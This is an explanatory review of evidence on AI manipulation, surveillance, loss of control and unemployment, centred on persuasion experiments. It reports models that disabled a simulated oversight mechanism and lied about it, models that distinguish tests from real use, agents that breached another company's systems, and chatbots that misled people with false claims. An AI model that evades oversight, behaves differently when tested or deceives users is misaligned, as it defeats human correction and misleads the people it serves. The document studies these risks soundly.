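# Evidence on harms from AI: manipulation, surveillance, loss of control and mass unemployment

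## The four predicted harms and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to produce text, images, predictions or actions. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer in ordinary language. Developers also build AI agents, which plan and use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal. Four common predictions of harm are that AI will manipulate people, let governments and companies watch whole populations, escape human control, and put large numbers of people out of work. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, wrote about losing control of machines long before anyone could test the idea.

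People can now test these predictions because AI systems are very widely used. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, estimated in July 2026 that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. More than half of working-age adults use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but under 10% do in many poorer countries. Current models write working software, answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, and generate realistic video. The panel cited research in which the length of software tasks that leading agents can finish doubled every four to seven months, and it expected agents to take on tasks lasting several days soon. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, and they work much worse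 in less common languages than in English.

### What each harm would look like

Manipulation is the hardest of the four harms to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion, which works by force or threats, and from rational persuasion, which works by honest reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers several rival definitions and the problems with each. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Their definition covers subliminal advertising but excludes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss and which most people would still call manipulative. Defining manipulation as all influence except coercion and rational persuasion is too broad, because anyone who also thinks manipulation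 is always wrong would have to condemn a friend's charm.

A more workable test is whether the influence changes people's beliefs or actions by means they would object to if they saw them. This covers hidden influence that would anger people once they learned of it, as well as nagging, which people already see and object to. A researcher could apply the test by showing participants the chatbot's instructions afterwards and asking whether they object.

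Most persuasion experiments measure how far opinions moved, which is not enough to identify manipulation. Costello and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. The model relied largely on facts, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, so this large change in belief was probably not the result of manipulation.

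Surveillance here means watching people on a scale that was once too expensive. Police could always follow one suspect or read one person's letters, but they could not do this for a whole city, because each watcher has to be paid and can attend to only a few people at a time. Software that recognises faces or reads messages removes most of that cost. The relevant evidence is therefore how many people a system covers, what it costs per person, and whether it reaches people who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Using such a system to find a missing child counts as surveillance under this definition, as does using it to find a dissident. Separate evidence is needed on what the authorities do with the information and whether people stop protesting or speaking freely.

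Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or through gradual delegation. Published definitions differ in strictness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It mostly leaves aside the gradual version, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) requires only that humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that ignores its limits for a weekend before engineers shut it down might count under the panel's definition but would not count under the stricter one. It therefore helps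 to know, for any event, who tried to stop the system, whether they succeeded, how long it took, and what they spent or lost in doing so.

Mass unemployment is a large, lasting, economy-wide rise in the share of people who want work and cannot find it, one that would not have happened without AI. It differs from job change, in which tasks shift within an occupation and some occupations shrink while others grow. By the UN panel's figures, over 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 were new compared with 1945, and there was no permanent mass unemployment in between. No agreed threshold separates the two, but a rise of several percentage points in a national unemployment rate, lasting for years, seems a fair minimum, since an ordinary recession can cause a shorter rise. The employment rate matters too, because people who give up looking for work are not counted as unemployed.

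Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies have high AI exposure. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. The 60% figure is often confused with a count of jobs lost, but an occupation with a high score can grow because its workers get more done.

### Four kinds of support

People defend predictions about these harms with four different kinds of support, and much of the disagreement comes from treating one kind as another.

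A *theoretical argument* explains how a harm could happen and what conditions it requires. For example, Bengio and colleagues reason that loss of control requires an AI system with sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Researchers can use such an argument to decide where to look, but not to establish that the conditions hold or how big the harm would be if they did.

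A *capability test* measures what an AI system can do under set conditions. Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and found that some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This shows that the behaviour is possible in that set-up, but gives little evidence of how often it occurs without such an instruction. Capability tests can also understate risk, because testers may miss an ability that a determined user would find. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

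An *incident* is a documented event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One such event shows that it can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar agents ran without trouble or how many similar events went unreported. Collections of incidents have the same weakness. Victims of AI-assisted fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, so a rising count may reflect more harm or just more reporting.

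A *measured effect* is an estimate of how much AI changed an outcome, relative to a comparison. For example, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online freelance platform were down by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. This is the only kind of support that measures the size of a harm in the world. The estimate covers the people, period and systems studied, which here means freelancers and an early chatbot. The figures for writers also don't represent freelance work as a whole, since demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24% after the same release.

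Ranking these kinds of evidence and counting only measured effects would be a mistake, because measured effects appear only after the harm has begun. For an irreversible loss of control, they might come too late to be useful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this an evidence dilemma, because governments need evidence to decide well but may have lost the chance to act by the time they have it. The dilemma is a reason to take theory and tests seriously, although a theory is still not a measured effect.

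### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Every claim about an AI system's effect depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system. Researchers can only estimate this, and their choice of comparison can completely change the answer. In an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues summarise, AI-written propaganda moved agreement by 21.2 points, a big effect compared with reading nothing. But real propaganda written by people moved agreement by 23 points. If the propagandist would otherwise have hired writers, AI did not make each text more persuasive, and any advantage must have been in cost or volume.

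The most reliable way to estimate a counterfactual is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people either to a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, or to a control group that goes without it. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the treatment. In the better experiments, researchers also preregister their hypotheses and analysis, which means making them public before collecting the data, so that they cannot choose whichever comparison came out best afterwards.

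To study harms such as mass unemployment or a surveillance state, researchers look for natural experiments, in which events outside their control have already created groups to compare, because they can't randomly assign countries or cities to these conditions.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (unaffected group after − before)

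In an invented example, employment of copywriters falls by 10% in the two years after a chatbot comes out, and employment of electricians falls by 3%. The estimated effect is −10 − (−3) = −7 percentage points, with the 3% standing in for general economic conditions. The estimate assumes that, without the chatbot, employment in both occupations would have changed at the same rate. Researchers can check whether it did in earlier years, but not whether it would have done so in the two years after the release. If interest rates rose at the same time and hit advertising harder than construction, they caused part of the 7-point difference. If some of the copywriters retrain as electricians, the chatbot has affected the comparison group too, and the estimate comes out too large.

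An *instrumental variable* is an outside factor that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether protests lead cities to buy surveillance cameras. Comparing cities with and without protests could mislead, because a tense city may have more protests and buy more cameras even if neither causes the other. The researcher could instead use rain, which keeps some protesters at home and has no obvious connection with camera budgets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of cities with dry weather have a protest and 16% later buy cameras, while in rainy cities the figures are 10% and 12%. Protests are 20 percentage points more common in dry cities and camera purchases are 4 points more common, so the estimate is that a protest raises the chance of a purchase by 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The estimate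 fails if rain affects purchases in some other way, for example because floods drain the city's budget. It also applies only to protests that would happen in dry weather but not in rain.

### Why a laboratory effect does not carry over directly

Even a perfect experiment measures an effect on the people who took part. Getting from there to a population takes further numbers, and predictions often leave them out. The following example is invented. A chatbot shifts support for a policy by 10 percentage points among people who talk to it. In the real campaign 5% of the population has such a conversation, and half of the shift lasts until the vote. Across the whole population the change is

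10 points × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 points.

In a country with 40 million voters, a shift of 0.25 points is 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote but far too few to decide most others. If the chatbot and the persistence of its effect stay the same, a prediction of mass manipulation has to assume much wider reach. Reaching half the population instead of 5% would shift the vote by 2.5 points. Reach here means the number of people who talk to a system that someone has set up to persuade them, which cannot be inferred from the billion weekly users.

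There are reasons to expect the 10 points to shrink outside the laboratory as well. Volunteers read what they are given, whereas a campaign has to win attention, and Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing content often costs more than producing it. People also have more to lose by changing their minds about real decisions, and they hear opposing arguments. But a short experiment could understate the effect of a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year. Bengio and colleagues also report that longer and more personal interactions tend to make AI content more persuasive. The laboratory figure is therefore not a reliable forecast of the effect in everyday life, which could be smaller or larger.

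### How the International AI Safety Report rates the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a consensus on this evidence. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the second edition, which came out in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so parts of it are already out of date in this fast-moving field.

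It has no rating for surveillance. The first edition dealt with privacy, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does cover surveillance and concludes that AI has expanded the *capacity* for population-scale monitoring, but this conclusion doesn't address how many people are being monitored.

Bengio and colleagues rate the laboratory evidence on manipulation as fairly strong, with AI systems often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds. They describe real-world use as documented but not yet widespread, with little systematic evidence that AI content works better than what people write themselves. They found no sign that AI had affected overall employment in the American and Danish data, though several research teams had found falling employment among early-career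 workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They report that economists disagree about what comes next, partly because of different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. In July, the UN panel also wrote that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects.

The February rating is most out of date on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control, partly because agents still failed at long tasks. Seven months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that a real system had a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio co-chairs that panel, so its conclusion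 partly reflects the same expert updating his view and is not an independent second opinion. The panel also named neglect of basic cybersecurity as a cause and did not predict a severe loss of control. People stopped the agents, so the breach was not a loss of control under the strict February definition. Under the panel's wording, it remains open whether people could count on stopping the next such breach.

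## Chatbots against expert human persuaders

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence. If he was right, a campaign with the best model could beat rivals who had a stronger case or more talented advocates. Until recently, the evidence only compared AI with people who weren't expert persuaders. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was often at least as good as non-experts at changing minds, but a model that beats a survey participant paid £12 an hour might still lose to someone who persuades people for a living.

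In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against debating champions and professional fundraisers. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They published a first version in June 2026 and revised it in November, narrowing the title to specify text-based dialogue.

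### How the contest worked

The participants were adults from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text chat with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that stuck to a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. They could leave after two turns, but the typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between people who talked to a persuader and people in the control group, adjusted for their initial ratings.

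The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information. To find skilled human opponents, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed over three weeks, and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Their 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, picking those they expected to argue best.

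| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
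| Returning debaters after coaching (43) | £30 | About 8 further hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best four persuaders in each group, except the random members of the public, won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned an average bonus of £8 to £10 per conversation, which increased with how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders, and was also more persuasive on all ten proposals. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, the best individual human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI average of 13.9. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which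 could hide an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone were exactly as good as the AI, chance would produce about 16.

### Why the models won

Coaching did little to make the returning debaters more persuasive. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They went on to make 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Their deficit relative to the AI conversations in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

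Slowing the AI down closed the gap completely. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added an AI condition with a delay of about 92 seconds and a target of 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers recalculated the limit every day:

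next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average length so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 at the halfway point. The next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −1.7 to +1.6.

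Hackenburg and colleagues explain this through information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. A model that writes long messages instantly can make more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed version. The other person hears more arguments, feels better informed and changes their views more. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI.

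The random assignment shows that speed and length matter, but not that the claims themselves persuade people, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding speed and length fixed. Long, instant messages also leave less time to think of a counterargument, and people may take many arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Outsiders cannot easily investigate this because institute policy allowed the researchers to share only 24 example transcripts. The chat software also made the task harder for the human persuaders, who could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers reasonably wanted to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a real campaign would let its staff paste prepared paragraphs, which might reduce the AI's lead.

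### Persuasion and accuracy

The interest in information density came from an earlier, larger set of experiments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political positions. They wanted to know which changes make a model more persuasive.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points when trained with ten times as much computing power. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, could matter more. For example, two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, and sent only that reply. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, but only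 0.6 points to commercial models' results. With this method, a small, freely available model matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group can build a persuasive chatbot without a leading lab's permission.

Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less effective than either. Tailoring messages to personal data, which is often the focus of fears about AI manipulation, added about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

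The more persuasive conversations also contained more falsehoods. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was more persuasive than its predecessor but about 13 points less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

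Accuracy and persuasiveness tend to trade off, but not always. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### Giving money and signing petitions

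The fourth experiment in the contest used real money, because people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. This made the AI more than three times as effective (the first version of the paper said nearly three), but the ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is a better summary, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

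Information density probably does not explain the donations. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which conversations with AI made people 12.8 to 19.7 points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Getting sympathisers to act is a form of influence, but it is different from changing people's beliefs against their will.

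### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The 2026 contest has the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in its first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers. They did not preregister this follow-up.

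These figures affect predictions about elections. The invented campaign in the previous section changed 100,000 minds, assuming half its effect lasted until the vote. If only 14% lasted, as it did for the AI in the long follow-up, the number falls to 28,000. A campaign that talked to people a month before the vote might retain 40% of its effect, or 80,000 changed minds. Repeated conversations could sustain the effect or add to it, but the contest did not test this.

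### From persuasion to manipulation

An AI can beat a debating champion without manipulating the audience. By the test in the previous section, influence is manipulation if people would object to the means once they saw them. Most people would object to invented facts, but few would object to accurate, relevant ones. Assessing the risk of manipulation therefore requires knowing how well AI persuades when it argues for something false, and how much of its effect depends on false claims.

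Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, studied this with a quiz in which every question had a right answer. Of 1,242 participants, 888 answered ten two-option questions for money and 354 earned money by persuading them. Some quiz takers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their persuader instead of a human, and others worked alone. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer.

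People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. Claude was therefore more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for the truth and when it deceived, and the deception cost people money. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the humans only at deception, although that comparison used people from two separate experiments.

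Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point per question, mostly because the quiz takers followed its wrong advice less often. Among people who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate of going along with Claude later fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's lead came partly from emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely". The AI models in the 2026 contest used fewer such words than the humans and still won, which counts against this as a general explanation.

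Ordinary political arguments offer fewer clues that a persuader is lying. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already confident in their view, and that this advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones.

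Whether false claims make a model more persuasive seems to depend on the subject. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the result is plausible for policy questions, where true arguments exist on both sides and a model has little need to invent any.

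Conspiracy theories are different, because the evidence mostly supports one side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. The standard model raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. People rated the model as more collaborative when it promoted the theory, perhaps because it was agreeing with a suspicion they already had, which resembles sycophancy. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by just 4.6. Most of its ability to mislead therefore came from falsehoods, and a one-sentence instruction removed much of it, though a malicious operator would leave that instruction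 out. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

The remaining 4.6 points count against any simple rule that accurate arguments are harmless. About nine in ten of the theories were false, but only 6% of the claims the model made for them under the accuracy instruction were clearly false, so it misled people largely with claims that were true or nearly true. Such claims can deceive as well as lies can when they leave out important facts.

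In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, sometimes explicitly instructing the model to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used such techniques did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting them in a transcript is not a reliable substitute for measuring their effect on people.

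The persuasion experiments show that AI can out-argue experts in text, and that a good part of what it says while doing so may be false. An operator who runs a chatbot knowing that 30% of its claims are false is manipulating people, whether or not software can have intentions. Changing many minds is not manipulation if the operator checks the claims and gives a fair picture. Tappin adds in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that political advertising is already full of spin and selective evidence, so the harm depends on what the chatbot replaces. This also applies to the results of the Hackenburg studies, which Tappin co-wrote, since a chatbot with 20% false claims could be better than some campaigns and worse than others.

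### Outside the paid survey

All these participants were paid and had agreed to talk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and the contest with experts measured only acceptance. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that the AI's lead held in people's first session and in 45 of 49 subgroups. They also argue that participants can't just have been telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because effects were still visible months later. Both replies are fair, but they don't show that busy people would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot, and the researchers concede that this level of engagement would be hard to reproduce. Everyday chatbots already have people's attention, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political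 views* (2026) suggests that covert arguments in those chats achieve little.

The contest also took place entirely in text between strangers, which may have disadvantaged the canvassers most. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that text is a large and growing medium, with political campaigns sending billions of messages each election cycle, and that earlier studies found only a small advantage for video over text. Neither point addresses conversations on a doorstep or with a friend the listener already trusts.

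No one in the contest had to persuade a person who was also hearing from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that if both sides had equally good AI, power would pass to the companies that decide what their models will argue for. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The nearest evidence is from Costello and colleagues, who gave everyone they had misled a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims. Afterwards, belief in the conspiracy theory was lower than it had been before the first conversation.

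## Covert persuasion and AI content in elections

A company that runs a chatbot can change the chatbot's instructions without telling anyone. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to spot, but a more careful operator might wait until a user mentioned something related and then add a sentence or two. By the test in the first section, this would be manipulation even if every sentence were true, because most people would object to a hidden instruction to change their minds.

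### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this kind of persuasion in a preregistered field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who joined used the service for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would get to know and trust it.

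In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

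The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into everyday talk about jobs, money and AI. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to wait for a natural opening, make its case in one or two sentences, and do so at most once per conversation. Participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. At the end, 2,566 of them answered questions about basic income.

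| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

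A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, so a change of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. The covert effect on attitudes is probably real, but the lower end of its interval is zero. The estimate for the yes-or-no question is even less certain, and could mean a slight backfire or a shift of almost 4 points. The open conversation moved people by about an eighth of the answer scale, similar to AI's effect in the contest with expert persuaders.

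### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The two attitude effects differ by a factor of about ten, only partly because the chatbot rarely raised basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

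Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as an argument for the assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one real argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on people who received one:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is an instrumental-variable estimate like the one in the first section, but it uses random assignment as the instrument instead of rain. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of two, leaving a factor of about five.

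Much of the rest is probably because the message was weak. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets gives people far less to think about than a long exchange full of facts. An earlier test on the same service supports this explanation. The researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to defend social media's effects on mental health, and paid people to discuss social media with it. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income. Hidden instructions can therefore work reasonably well when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

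Timing also makes the open conversation look more effective by comparison. People answered questions immediately after it, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for everyone. This comparison is only suggestive, because those people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks later, when the covert effect turned out so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 21-point effect would have lasted. If it had faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments, about 8 points would have remained after a month, still far more than the covert effect of 1 point.

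The experiment is a weaker test of repeated persuasion than its title suggests. People in the covert group had on average only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The third of users whose earlier chats gave the chatbot the most openings to argue averaged 1.9 such conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, and their views moved no further. That difference is too small to tell us much about the effect of a hundred such conversations.

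Heavier persuasion would be hard to hide, because even the restrained version raised people's ratings of the chatbot as biased or trying to persuade them by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They trusted it and used it as much as the other groups, but their willingness to keep using it fell by 0.14 points. Their views on basic income moved by only 0.05 points on a scale of the same length, so the operator lost more goodwill than it gained in persuasion. These users had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

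Chatbots have fewer opportunities to persuade people about elections than about economics. Velez and colleagues classified only 0.7% of conversations on their service in the last months before the midterm elections as about those elections. They also cite an analysis of 250,000 American conversations from late September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

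### The deepfakes of 2024

Most public worry about AI and elections was about deepfakes, which are fake images, recordings and videos of real people. In May 2023, Business Insider ran the headline "The next election can't handle a world powered by ChatGPT". In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and named AI as one reason. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary.

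The reviews that followed found no election that deepfakes had clearly swung. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by the magazine WIRED. Half involved no intent to deceive, and most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year. However, Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers only rate what they find. Neither review supports the forecasts, but neither measured effects on votes, so they don't prove that deepfakes had no effect.

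In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, gave a plausible reason why so little had happened. He argued that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). American political campaigns can buy airtime, so they do not have that problem, but they barely used AI in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that year's campaigns.

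### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan group had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, 2026, backed by $137 million in spending. More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure. After the November vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

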